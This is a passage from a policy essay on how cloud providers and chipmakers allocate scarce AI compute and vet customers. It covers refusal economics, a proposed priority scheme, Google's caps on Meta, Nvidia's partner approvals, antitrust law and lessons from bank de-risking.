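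If the provider refuses a customer while others are waiting, the next customer takes the GPU and pays the same $4. The provider still makes $3.50 an hour, so the refusal costs it almost nothing. If nobody is waiting, the GPU sits idle and the provider loses the $3.50.

Most real cases fall somewhere between these two. If *f* is the share of the refused hours that the provider manages to rent to someone else, and *n* is the price the other customer pays, then the cost of the refusal per GPU-hour is:

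(4 − 0.50) − *f* × (*n* − 0.50)

With *f* = 1 and *n* = 4, the cost is zero. With *f* = 0 it is $3.50.

If a provider refused an order for 1,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 2.16 million GPU-hours, and the machines sat idle for that time, the refusal would cost it about $7.6 million. During a shortage, the provider might need a day to hand the machines to the next customer, which would cost $84,000. If the review also took $16,000 of staff time, the total would be $100,000.

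The difference affects how suspicious a provider needs to be to refuse a customer. Suppose it expects to lose $50 million in legal costs and business if the customer turns out to be building a weapon. With idle machines, refusing makes financial sense only if the provider puts the chance of this above about 15%, but in the shortage a 0.2% chance is enough. The provider could then refuse on weak evidence, such as an owner it can't identify or a purpose that doesn't fit the order.

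This calculation rests on three main assumptions. First, there must be a queue of customers who want the same type of machine in the same place for about as long. Second, the next customer must pay a similar price. If that customer paid $3.80 instead of $4, refusing the 1,000-GPU order would cost about $430,000 more. Third, vetting must be cheap compared with the value of the order, which is plausible for 1,000 GPUs over three months but not for one GPU over an afternoon.

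The assumptions fit medium-sized customers best. A provider that turns away an AI lab wanting 100,000 accelerators for five years may not find a comparable customer, and any customer it refuses can take its other business elsewhere in protest. Even so, Amazon's refusal to sell two large customers all of its Graviton capacity suggests that a long queue gives a provider some freedom to refuse customers.

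Refusing an honest customer by mistake also costs the provider almost nothing, but the customer may lose months of work. A shortage makes it easier for providers to act on suspicion but gives them little financial reason to check whether it is right.

### A scheme that links vetting to the queue

A provider could combine these ideas in a scheme with a size threshold, a priority rule, contract terms, a reserve and an appeal. Most of these elements come from published proposals, but those proposals mainly describe duties a government would impose. The numbers below, and the rule that verified customers go first, are illustrations.

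The scheme starts with a threshold that triggers a review. A provider can calculate a customer's total computing use by multiplying the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the share of that speed actually used and the number of seconds they run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives this formula for auditing cloud providers. Egan and Heim propose that the provider set alerts at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that it can finish the checks in time.

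Their threshold was meant for the most advanced models. A provider that wanted to use its queue for safety would probably set a lower one, say 200 accelerators at once or 400,000 GPU-hours within 90 days. On H100s, 400,000 GPU-hours comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, a fortieth of the estimate for GPT-4. The lower threshold would cover many more customers than Egan and Heim intended and still miss some important models, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

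The provider should add up use across linked accounts. When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split their deposits to stay below the limit, and AI customers could do the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they could also divide a project among several providers. Heim and colleagues suggest looking at how fast a customer uses computing power as well as how much, since a very high rate may reveal one part of a larger project.

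Some people doubt that size is the right trigger. Before the US government adopted its 2023 executive order on AI, the technology blog Interconnected argued that the customer's identity matters most, because a regulator would want to know about a terrorist group running even a tiny job. That is a good reason to check every customer against sanctions lists, which takes little effort, but a weaker reason to ask every customer about owners and plans, which takes time on both sides.

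Once an order passes the threshold, the provider checks the customer. Egan and Heim list proof of incorporation, the names of directors, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and a general statement of purpose. If the customer plans to rent the machines to others, the provider should ask about those renters too. Warning signs include unclear funding and a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need.

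Customers who pass the provider's checks go ahead of those who have not yet completed them. Suppose 1,000 accelerators become free for 90 days, and the provider keeps 100 for its reserve. Four companies want 300 each. Three have passed the checks, but the fourth, which asked first, has not named its owners. If the provider served them in order of arrival, the fourth would get its 300 and one of the verified companies would get none. Under the scheme, the three verified companies get 300 each, and the fourth waits until it completes the checks and more accelerators become free.

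If only two verified companies had applied, 300 accelerators would be left over, and a rule based only on priority would give them to the fourth applicant. Such a rule therefore suits customers the provider doesn't know yet, but a customer the provider has good reason to think dangerous is ineligible, regardless of the length of the queue. Egan and Heim's proposal is stricter than this illustration, because a customer who reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access.

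The US government has tried a similar combination of size limits and approved buyers for chip exports. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let limited amounts of computing power go to most countries and allowed approved companies to build data centers abroad under a single authorization, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. But in May 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce certain new requirements of the rule, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The rule is therefore a precedent for the design but offers little evidence of how well it works.

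A check at the start is of limited use if the customer can change its plans afterward. The contract should therefore let the provider ask for an explanation when use no longer fits the stated purpose, such as when a company that said it would run a chatbot appears to be training a large model. Heim and colleagues propose that providers add safety conditions to their terms of service and enforce them by reducing, slowing or ending access. The provider could first look at billing records and other general information, without reading the customer's code or data.

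Someone also has to audit the provider, because it may own part of an AI lab or compete with its customers. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks and possibly licenses for providers, with extra scrutiny for those that have close financial ties to an AI developer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers report each customer's total use to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. For a voluntary scheme, the auditor could also compare the order in which customers applied with the order in which the provider served them.

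A cloud provider could reserve some capacity for defensive and safety work, such as finding software flaws so that developers can fix them, or testing whether models deceive their users. The idea of favoring such work comes from Sastry and colleagues, but they describe a government reserve. The provider-run reserve is an illustration and would be far smaller. AWS already holds back some capacity for Bedrock and on-demand customers, so reserving machines for a chosen purpose would not be new. The provider would still have to vet applicants, because attackers could also use a tool that finds software flaws.

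A shortage makes it cheaper for a provider to refuse a suspicious customer but more expensive to help a deserving one. If a provider rents 100 reserved GPUs to safety researchers for $2 an hour instead of $4, it still makes money on machines that would otherwise be idle, because $2 more than covers the running costs. In a shortage, when other customers would pay the full price, the same discount loses the provider about $1.75 million a year in revenue. Under Sastry and colleagues' subsidies, the public would pay the difference.

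Finally, customers need a way to appeal when a provider delays or refuses their requests for capacity. Heim and colleagues include a process for "appeal and corrective action" in their account of government regulation, and Sastry and colleagues want courts to be able to review official decisions. A provider could offer something similar. It would give written reasons unless the law forbids it, and someone who had no part in the original decision would rule on the appeal within five working days.

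Even a fairly accurate review would produce many appeals. Suppose 1,000 customers pass the size threshold in a year and five of them are dangerous. A review that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 3% of the others would delay about 30 honest customers. An honest customer gains very little by winning an appeal after the machines have gone to someone else, so the provider should hold the customer's place in the queue while it decides the appeal.

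## The case that allocation follows revenue and strategy

A provider that adopted such a scheme would have to change a queue it already runs for other purposes. A skeptic would say it runs that queue to make money and stay ahead of competitors. On this view, safety affects who is eligible for capacity but has little to do with who gets it first. A well-documented example is Google's decision in 2026 to limit how much Meta could use its Gemini models.

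### Google's limits on Meta

Around March 2026, Google told Meta that it couldn't supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, according to three unnamed people familiar with the matter cited by the Financial Times on June 28. Google and Meta declined to comment to the newspaper, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Hiru News' *Google limits Meta's use of its Gemini AI models*.

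The limits were still in place in late June and had delayed some of Meta's internal AI projects. Meta also told its staff to use tokens more efficiently, though the Financial Times, quoted by Nusca (2026) in *Google*, attributes this partly to a wider effort to cut AI costs. Google had limited several other customers too. Meta lost the most because it wanted so much capacity, but the reports don't give the amounts it requested or received.

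The reported reason for the limits is a shortage. Google may also have been glad to slow Meta down, since Meta develops AI models that compete with Gemini, but that is an inference. Even a neutral rule would have taken the most capacity from Meta, because an equal percentage cut takes more from larger requests. If Google had cut every large customer's request by 20%, a request for 100 units would have lost 20, and a request for 10 would have lost two.

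There is good evidence that the shortage was real. Google was renting GPUs from SpaceX at a high price. It had changed its usage limits for ordinary Gemini subscribers, which now depend on how complex their requests are and how long the conversation is, instead of just the number of prompts. Quartz also took this change as a sign of tight capacity.

Google also supplies its competitors with chips. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimate that Google has committed to rent hundreds of thousands more TPUs to Anthropic and Meta by the end of 2027. Renting Meta so many chips suggests that Google isn't trying to hold back Meta's AI work. Anthropic's models also compete with Gemini, but The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity* reports that Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic,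 in a deal that includes five gigawatts of TPU capacity over five years. Google profits from Anthropic as a customer and as an investment, so it has reasons to serve this competitor well.

None of this rules out a strategic motive in Meta's case. Google might care less about keeping a customer that is already moving to its own models. Testing this would require comparing Meta's treatment with that of an equally large customer that doesn't compete with Google, and the reports contain no such comparison.

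Google's limits reduced Meta's access to a model it relied on partly to protect its users. Meta had chosen Gemini to remove harmful content and detect scams because it did this better than Meta's own Llama models, according to The Star's *Google caps Meta’s use of Gemini AI, Financial Times reports*. 华尔街见闻 reported that Meta also used Gemini, alongside other models such as Anthropic's Claude, for customer service, advertising chatbots and coding.

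It is unclear whether those users were worse off. Meta could have put moderation first and made its programmers wait, and it was already moving work to its newer Muse Spark model. *Google reportedly capped Meta's use of Gemini AI for coding and chatbots* (Dent, 2026) doesn't mention moderation in its headline, and the reports don't say that more scams got through.

A provider that allocated capacity for safety would probably have treated scam detection differently from advertising chatbots. Google could, for example, have given Meta's moderation work its own quota and cut everything else. The reports mention no such exception, only a shortfall in Meta's total capacity, which would leave Meta to decide which projects had to wait. This makes sense if revenue determines allocation, because Google earns the same from a token whether Meta uses it to catch a scammer or to write an advertisement.

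### Who comes first inside Google

Google's own teams compete with its customers for the same chips. On Alphabet's April 29 earnings call (*2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, 2026), an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, how he divides scarce capacity between internal and external projects. Pichai said he starts with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, needs to train the most advanced models. Google then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Google Cloud. He added that Cloud would have earned more if Google had been able to meet demand.

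Pichai didn't mention safety in his answer. The omission is weak evidence by itself, since he was talking to investors, and Google could vet customers before they reach the queue. But the analyst had asked what "types of screens" Google uses to decide who gets capacity, and Pichai named only research needs, planning and demand.

In a podcast interview published on October 20, Pichai said that Google is "forgoing short-term revenues" from Cloud because DeepMind has first claim on capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). Cloud's plans depend on forecasts, signs of customer demand and existing commitments. A new customer would find it "incredibly difficult" to get capacity for 2027.

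Pichai's reasons for putting DeepMind first are strategic. According to 龙's *谷歌CEO最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the interview, he argues that a company with the most advanced models sees new capabilities before others do and can prepare for the next generation of technology. It can also use those models to build better ones. Seeing new capabilities early might also help Google prepare for dangerous ones, but the account presents it as a competitive advantage.

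Google's leaders are therefore willing to give up sales for a goal they consider more important, although Pichai didn't say how much revenue this costs. In principle they could do the same for safety, but the incentives are different. A better Gemini may eventually earn back the lost revenue, while the benefit of keeping out a dangerous customer goes mostly to people outside the company.

Researchers at Google are less comfortable with the same arrangement. *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star, describes Andrew Dai, who worked in Google's AI lab. Dai noticed that Gemini couldn't tell from photographs who was winning a board game, and he wanted to build AI that understood images better. He concluded that he would never get enough computing power for this at Google, so he left to found a startup, Elorian.

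Dai said a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work as a result. Researchers who want more capacity now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini. Google told Bloomberg it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for balancing the needs of customers and users with long-term research. Pichai spends an hour a week reviewing how much capacity each project and team uses, according to ARPU.

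The pressure could also affect safety research. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that some researchers at top labs work on language models because those are the priority, and that they may get no accelerators otherwise. McGrath is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, which is one approach to making them safer. The remark wasn't specifically about safety research, but if capacity goes first to the next model, safety researchers have to show that their work contributes to it or compete with everyone else for what remains.

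Some outside analysts doubt that DeepMind comes first when Google allocates chips. Kan and colleagues wrote in August that Google Cloud had won the internal fight for them. They estimate that Google is directly selling Anthropic more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to those it rents out. If Google put DeepMind above everything else, it would presumably keep more of its TPUs.

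They were writing before Google released Gemini 4 and before Pichai contradicted them in an October interview. Both accounts may be partly right. Google could reserve enough capacity for its main training runs and still favor paying customers over researchers with experimental ideas, as The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming* suggests. The disagreement is about how Google weighs immediate revenue against its long-term position, and neither account treats safety as a reason for Google's priorities.

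### Amazon and the AI labs

In May, AWS told its engineers to stop wasting CPU capacity so that it would have enough to sell to customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers*, which summarizes a report by The Information. AI agents have increased demand for these general-purpose processors. Engineers who used to get a machine within hours said they now wait days.

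The case shows how AWS responds when its own staff and paying customers want the same machines. It is weak evidence of how AWS divides its AI chips, because it doesn't involve accelerators. If AWS returns the freed machines to the general pool, its usual rules determine which customers get them.

OpenAI's decision to reserve capacity for ChatGPT and Codex is also an ordinary commercial choice, since a company that let its main product slow down to serve other businesses could lose many of its users.

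The low limits that OpenAI and Anthropic set for new accounts are a partial exception, because one of their purposes is to prevent abuse. But they restrict small new customers more than the customers who use the most capacity.

### Whether commercial rules screen by accident

Rules designed to make money might still keep out dangerous customers. A provider that reserves thousands of accelerators for one company for three years needs to know that the company can pay in the third year, so it will ask who is signing the contract, who owns the company and where its money comes from. Egan and Heim's proposed checks include some of the same questions. A group that wants to stay anonymous would struggle to answer them, and prepayment excludes anyone who can't raise the money.

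Favoring established customers improves safety only to the extent that they are safer than the applicants they displace. Suppose 200 established companies and 800 newcomers apply for 200 large blocks of capacity, and two of the established companies and 16 of the newcomers are dangerous. The provider would serve two dangerous customers if it chose only established companies, compared with an average of 3.6 if it chose at random.

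Compared with a random draw, favoring established companies would therefore keep out one or two dangerous customers, but it would also take places from about 157 harmless newcomers. If only eight of the newcomers who applied were dangerous, both groups would be equally risky and the rule would have no safety benefit. These numbers are invented, but they show that a provider can't count every applicant it turns away as a danger avoided, because it would have had to turn away 800 under any rule.

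Price does little to screen out small projects. At the mid-October index price, 16 of Nvidia's B200 accelerators cost about $16,000 for a week, which many criminal groups could afford. Renting 400 of them for 90 days would cost about $5.2 million, which would stop most criminals but not a government.

New companies can also get large amounts of capacity if they have investors. Anna Goldie left DeepMind to co-found Ricursive Intelligence, a startup that launched in late 2025 and has raised $335 million. Goldie told Bloomberg that Ricursive had obtained about as much computing power as Google had offered to persuade her to stay. The investors presumably vetted the founders and their plans, and a provider may benefit from that vetting. But investors mainly want to know whether a company will make money, and a profitable company can still build something dangerous.

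Meta's case also shows that being rich and well known doesn't guarantee a customer all the capacity it wants. Google supplied less than Meta asked for, even though part of the work was protective. Commercial rules may screen out some dangerous projects by accident, but they can also hold up useful safety work.

Knowing a customer's identity is most useful after something has gone wrong. The provider can close the account, the police know whom to question, and victims know whom to sue. The risk of these consequences gives a company with valuable assets and a reputation good reason to be careful. It has less effect on an organization that its own government protects, or on a company that doesn't realize how dangerous its project is. An attacker who steals an established customer's login may also get that customer's high limits and a payment record that makes heavy use look normal.

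The idea of accidental screening is harder to defend for AI labs. They sign long contracts, buy enormous amounts of capacity and are easy to identify, so commercial rules put them near the front of the queue. They are also the companies most able to train a model that they can't control or that millions of people could misuse. A provider can confirm that a lab is solvent and properly incorporated without learning anything about what its next model will be able to do.

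## The case against leaving the choice to private firms

Even if a provider learned enough about the labs and everyone else in the queue to identify the dangerous customers, some people would not want it to decide who gets capacity. Providers are private companies that invest in some of their customers and compete with others, and they have few obligations to customers they refuse. Nvidia faced a similar objection in 2026, when it reportedly tried to control who could rent chips it had sold.

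### Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership

Smaller cloud companies often can't borrow enough to buy accelerators in large numbers. On July 1, 2026, Nvidia introduced the AI Compute Partnership for them. A neocloud buys Nvidia's chips with credit support from Nvidia and rents them out, and Nvidia takes a share of the rent on top of the purchase price. Nvidia also rents any capacity for which the neocloud can't find customers. Nvidia named two early partners in its launch announcement: Sharon AI, which would deploy up to 40,000 GPUs, and Firmus, which was building a campus in Indonesia for up to 170,000. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (2026), the scheme was meant for customers such as Together AI, which need capacity quickly but don't want to commit to years of buying hardware.

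On August 27, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. According to Deborah Sophia's summary for Reuters, Nvidia had told some cloud companies they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, and had signaled that it preferred several smaller AI firms to one large customer. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) reports that some of the cloud companies replied that choosing customers was their own business. Nvidia employees also worried that the scheme could attract antitrust scrutiny.

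Nvidia denied the pause the next day. A spokesperson said the scheme was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. Both accounts could be true, since the Journal had reported a halt to some deals, not the end of the scheme.

None of these reports connects approval to safety or gives the criteria for it, and Nvidia's launch announcement doesn't mention approving customers. Nvidia's reported preference for several smaller firms suggests a financial motive. It had promised to rent any capacity the neoclouds couldn't rent out, so it stood to lose a lot if a single large customer left or stopped paying. It may also have wanted to comply with export rules. In November it reportedly told cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of their business (Stan,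 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*), but no report links that limit to the approvals in the partnership.

A supplier that wanted to keep chips from dangerous users would need much the same power. It would have to use its contracts with direct buyers to approve those buyers' customers. A neocloud would see the same clause either way and couldn't easily tell whether safety was the reason for a particular refusal. The neoclouds could at least object, because Nvidia needed their signatures, but an AI startup that failed to get approval had no contract with Nvidia and nothing to bargain with.

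Nvidia's control might also have done some good. A neocloud left to itself may prefer one large, reliable customer, and Nvidia's preference would have kept capacity open to smaller customers. The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) points out that a pause would hurt the cloud companies least able to find other financing. It also reports that no regulator had opened an inquiry into the programme by late August.

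### Owning part of the competition

A provider that owns part of an AI lab gains when that lab's competitors fall behind. The Next Web reported in July that Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies, including OpenAI, in the first half of 2026. Nvidia has separately agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing power, according to The American Bazaar. Google is an investor in Anthropic as well as its supplier and competitor.

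In a January 2025 report, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The investments gave the cloud companies some consultation or control rights, and the labs had to spend much of the money on their investors' clouds. FTC staff warned that such partnerships could affect other developers' access to computing power and make it harder for the labs to switch providers. They didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

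A shortage makes this conflict of interest worse because it lowers the cost of refusing a competitor of the provider's favored lab as much as it lowers the cost of refusing a suspicious customer. In the earlier example, refusing an order for 1,000 GPUs for 90 days cost the provider about $100,000 in a shortage and $7.6 million when it had idle machines. Suppose the provider owns 15% of a lab that competes with the customer. Its share of the lab's gain would cover the cost of refusing if the delay were worth about $670,000 to the lab in a shortage, or about $50 million when the provider had idle machines.

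A provider could favor its own business interests without lying about its reasons. An employee reviewing orders might honestly find a competitor's plans more worrying than similar plans from a lab the provider partly owns. Outsiders already can't tell whether strategy influenced Google's limits on Meta, and a safety review based on secret evidence would be even harder to check.

The Justice Department has been asking for years whether Nvidia misuses its control over scarce chips. In 2024, officials worried that Nvidia made it hard for customers to switch suppliers (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia said it allocated GPUs fairly, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. DoJ launches Nvidia antitrust investigation*. That summer, ten advocacy groups accused the company of using scarce supply to gain a strong position as an investor (Fortune, 2024).

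The investigation continues under President Trump and covers Nvidia's investments and whether it pressured buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). 鲍 reports in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* that officials have also asked whether Nvidia offered bigger chip allocations to customers who agreed to buy its networking equipment and Groq processors, but adds that an investigation is no proof of wrongdoing. The questions do show why control of the queue is so valuable to a company, since a customer who badly needs chips may agree to a lot to move up.

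Defenders of provider-run vetting would respond by proposing published criteria and outside audits. A provider can publish its grounds for refusal but keep its detection methods private, since publishing every warning sign would help attackers avoid them. Comparing refusal rates would help an auditor check how the provider treats hundreds of startups, but there are too few top labs for a meaningful comparison. For those labs, the auditor would have to read the files and ask whether the provider would have accepted the same answers from a lab it had invested in.

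### When the law lets a company refuse

In the US, a company can normally choose its customers. The Supreme Court said so in 1919, in a case against the soap maker Colgate, but made an exception for companies trying to create or keep a monopoly.

Antitrust law makes only a narrow exception to a company's right to choose its customers. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen stopped offering a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It even refused to sell that competitor lift tickets at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company, which had given up sales without a convincing business reason. In 2004 the Court called the case "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. A cloud provider with a long queue gives up almost no sales when it refuses a customer, so a lawsuit modeled on *Aspen Skiing* would be harder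 to win during a shortage.

European Union law is stricter with dominant companies. Under the *Bronner* judgment of 1998, a dominant company may have to share something it built for its own use if a competitor can't do business without it and a refusal would leave that competitor unable to compete. In 2025 the EU's top court relaxed this test for platforms that a company has opened to others. The case concerned Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto, its software for cars. Cloud services are also built for outside customers, so a court might apply the relaxed test to them, though the judgment didn't concern scarce chips.

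The table gives the general position. The details of a case could change any of these answers.

| What the company does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A company without market power refuses a customer | Usually lawful | Usually lawful |
| A dominant company refuses a competitor | Rarely unlawful | Unlawful in some cases, unless the company can justify it |
| A dominant company gives less to customers who buy from its rivals | Can be unlawful | Can be unlawful |
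| Competing companies agree to refuse a customer | High legal risk | High legal risk |
| A supplier limits whom its buyers may serve | Courts weigh the harm against the benefit | Often stricter than in the US |

A safety reason can be a defence, but the company needs evidence for it. In the Android Auto case, the court accepted that a company may refuse access that would endanger the security of its platform. In 1991, a lower EU court rejected a safety defence from Hilti, a maker of nail guns, which said it had discouraged customers from using other companies' nails because they were dangerous. The judges pointed out that Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and that Hilti had never asked those authorities to act. They held that it wasn't a dominant company's job to act on its own initiative to remove products it considered dangerous.

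By the same reasoning, a dominant cloud provider would have a stronger defence if the law required it to refuse certain customers, or if it had reported its concerns to an authority. Its defence might also be stronger if no authority was responsible for dealing with the danger, since Hilti lost partly because such an authority existed.

American courts are suspicious of safety arguments when competitors act together. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AWS, Microsoft and Google can probably each refuse a suspicious customer alone, but an agreement to refuse everyone on a shared blacklist could look like a boycott.

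Cloud providers may also have too little market power for the strictest rules to apply. AWS had about 30% of the world cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group, and US and European courts usually look for a much larger share. Market share may understate a provider's power, though. In July 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power in Britain, where fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Nvidia has a much larger share of the accelerator market, so the strictest rules are more likely to apply to it.

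Even a successful competition case would help only some of the customers that providers refuse. The law protects competition, so a biology startup that a provider mistakes for a threat may have no claim if it doesn't compete with the provider or a company the provider favors.

### Reasons, appeals and confidential plans

Such a startup would have to rely on its contract, which may promise it little, or on the provider's goodwill. The EU's Digital Services Act gives customers of hosting services, including cloud services, a right to reasons when a provider suspends them over illegal content or a breach of its terms. That right doesn't obviously help a customer still waiting for machines.

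Providers could offer an appeal voluntarily, as in the scheme described earlier, but the person hearing it would work for the company that made the decision. An outside reviewer would be more independent, like the ombudsmen in several countries who settle complaints against banks and telephone companies without a court case. If telling a suspect what gave them away would help them try again, the provider could show that evidence only to the reviewer, but the customer would then have to answer an accusation without knowing all of it.

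If a government made the whole decision, it would be easier to challenge in court, but officials could favor national champions or punish political opponents. Sastry and colleagues raised a similar worry about their own idea of a government reserve. Under a middle course, the law would define the dangerous uses and the evidence needed, providers would carry out the checks, and an independent body would hear appeals. Providers would keep their ordinary commercial discretion over everyone who passed.

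Vetting also requires customers to reveal more of their plans. A provider that receives an order for 2,000 accelerators for three months from March can already estimate roughly when the customer's next model will be ready and how large it may be. If the provider also asks about the purpose, it may learn about an unannounced drug or product. FTC staff found that the partnerships they studied could give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others didn't have. Google and Amazon sell their own AI models, so unlike a bank reviewing a loan application, they may be competing with the customer whose plans they see.

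A provider can reduce this risk by keeping its vetting staff apart from the teams that build its models, or by paying an outside firm to collect the documents and report only whether the customer passed. Neither measure hides the order from the provider, which has to know how many machines to supply. Customers would also have to trust the outside firm, whose files would be valuable to thieves.

### What happened when banks vetted customers

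Banks show what can go wrong even when the vetting company has no stake in its customers' plans. A bank that drops an honest customer usually loses only that customer's fees, but one that serves a criminal risks large penalties. In 2012, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities $1.9 billion over failures that had let drug cartels launder money. Many banks have therefore turned to what regulators call de-risking, closing the accounts of whole groups, such as money-transfer firms and charities working in war zones, without finding anything wrong with the individual customers.

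In 2013, for example, Barclays decided to close the account of Dahabshiil, a company through which many Somalis abroad sent money to their families, because it was worried about money laundering in the industry. Dahabshiil sued in the High Court in London, arguing among other things that Barclays was abusing a dominant position. The judge ordered the bank to keep the account open until a trial, but the two sides settled first. Dahabshiil was large enough to pay for the lawsuit, but a small charity in the same position would probably have had to look for another bank.

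In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, an American group that represents nonprofits, reported that about two-thirds of US charities working abroad had trouble with their banks. Most faced delays, fees or demands for more documents, and account closures were much less common. The US Treasury concluded in its 2023 strategy on de-risking that profitability was the main factor in banks' decisions. A small account may never earn enough to cover the cost of checking a risky customer properly.

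Cloud providers could end up doing the same. If a rule fined them heavily for serving one dangerous customer but not for turning away 50 honest ones, they would have an incentive to refuse anyone who took long to check. In a shortage, they would have even less reason to hesitate than banks do. Customers from certain countries or fields, such as virology, might be refused wherever they applied.

Some of the legal protections banks have would help cloud providers act on good evidence. US law protects banks from lawsuits for reporting suspicious activity to the authorities, and another provision lets them share information about suspected money laundering with each other. A similar law could let cloud providers warn one another without the legal risk of a blacklist.

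Protecting providers from lawsuits over good-faith refusals would let them turn away a real threat without fear of a long court case, but it would also remove one of the few consequences they face for a mistake. A legislature could reasonably limit the protection to providers that give written reasons and allow an independent appeal. Britain has moved in this direction with banks. Rules that took effect in April 2026 generally require payment firms to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing a new customer's account, with exceptions for suspected crime.

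### Who loses first

Paperwork costs about the same for a small order as for a large one. If a customer spends $2,000 on lawyers and documents to pass a review, that adds 20% to a $10,000 order but only 0.04% to a $5 million one. A large company probably has the documents ready, while a university laboratory may need approval from an administrator unfamiliar with AI chips. Laboratories with many foreign students or unusual funding could also trigger more warnings.

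A size threshold spares the smallest customers most of this, and a customer could pass one review and use the result with several providers. Governments can also supply capacity by other criteria. In the US, the National Science Foundation launched a pilot of a shared AI research resource in 2024. Researchers apply by explaining their projects, and successful applicants get computing time without having to outbid anyone. Cloud companies and Nvidia donate some of that time.

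Customers in poorer countries have a further problem, because the provider and its machines are usually abroad. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the locations where six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered GPUs in October 2023. China and the US had 49 of the 101 locations, and most countries had none. Only the US and the Netherlands had Nvidia's H100, then the best chip for training. The count is three years old and leaves out TPUs and smaller providers. It also leaves out the number of chips at each location, which the companies keep secret.

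Although Kenya had no such location in the count, a laboratory there can still rent machines in another country. But Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that a government can enforce its rules more easily on machines inside its borders. If an American provider refused the laboratory after a mistaken review, Kenya's government would have little power to make the provider reconsider. Unless American law gave foreign customers a right to appeal, the laboratory would have to accept whatever process the provider offered.

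## What providers check about customers today

Cloud providers check that customers can pay and sometimes verify who they are, but they ask few customers what they will use the machines for. A laboratory in Kenya that wanted a few GPUs would probably not face a safety review. AI labs do the most thorough vetting, which they use to decide who gets their most dangerous models.

### Opening an account

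To open an AWS account, a customer enters an email address, contact details and a payment method, then confirms a phone number with a code. AWS says activation typically takes minutes. These details help AWS collect payment and block automated sign-ups, but they don't reveal who owns a company or what it plans to do. Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud also start with contact and payment details.

AWS asks for more in India, where rules from 2022 require cloud companies to validate their customers' names. A business there must submit documents and name a director or someone else who runs its operations, and AWS activates the account only if the customer passes the check. AWS already has a system for checking documents at sign-up, which it could extend to other countries.

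Among the neoclouds, Lambda rents GPUs by the hour to customers who sign up online with a payment card. CoreWeave, which is much larger, earned 77% of its 2024 revenue from two customers. It gets to know such customers through long negotiations, but its main concern is whether they will pay.

In October 2025, AWS also stopped requiring Bedrock customers to activate most models by hand before using them, according to its *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). Anthropic still requires first-time customers to submit a form with a website address and a description of the intended use. But AWS grants access as soon as it receives the form, before any employee could read it, and customers who connect through one of Bedrock's newer interfaces don't need to submit it. The form might still help later if a customer's requests don't match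 the stated use, for example if someone who described an insurance chatbot starts asking for malware.

Microsoft has also loosened its checks. It used to make customers apply before they could use OpenAI's models on Azure, but it dropped this requirement for most models and kept it for customers who want to change the content filters or abuse monitoring. Both companies made these changes during a shortage, when turning a customer away would have lost them little revenue. The old checks may have stopped few dangerous customers, but their removal counts against the idea that scarcity by itself leads providers to vet more.

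In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a check that organizations had to pass to use its most advanced models. The check required a government ID, and each ID could verify only one organization, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI may now also ask for a company's registration number, official documents and intended use, and screen the company for risk.

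OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lists common reasons for failure, most of which concern paperwork, such as an expired ID or a name that doesn't match the records. An organization can also fail for not meeting "current eligibility requirements". OpenAI doesn't explain individual decisions beyond its initial notice, and its staff can't override them. Only some applicants can appeal or try again.

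### Asking for more capacity

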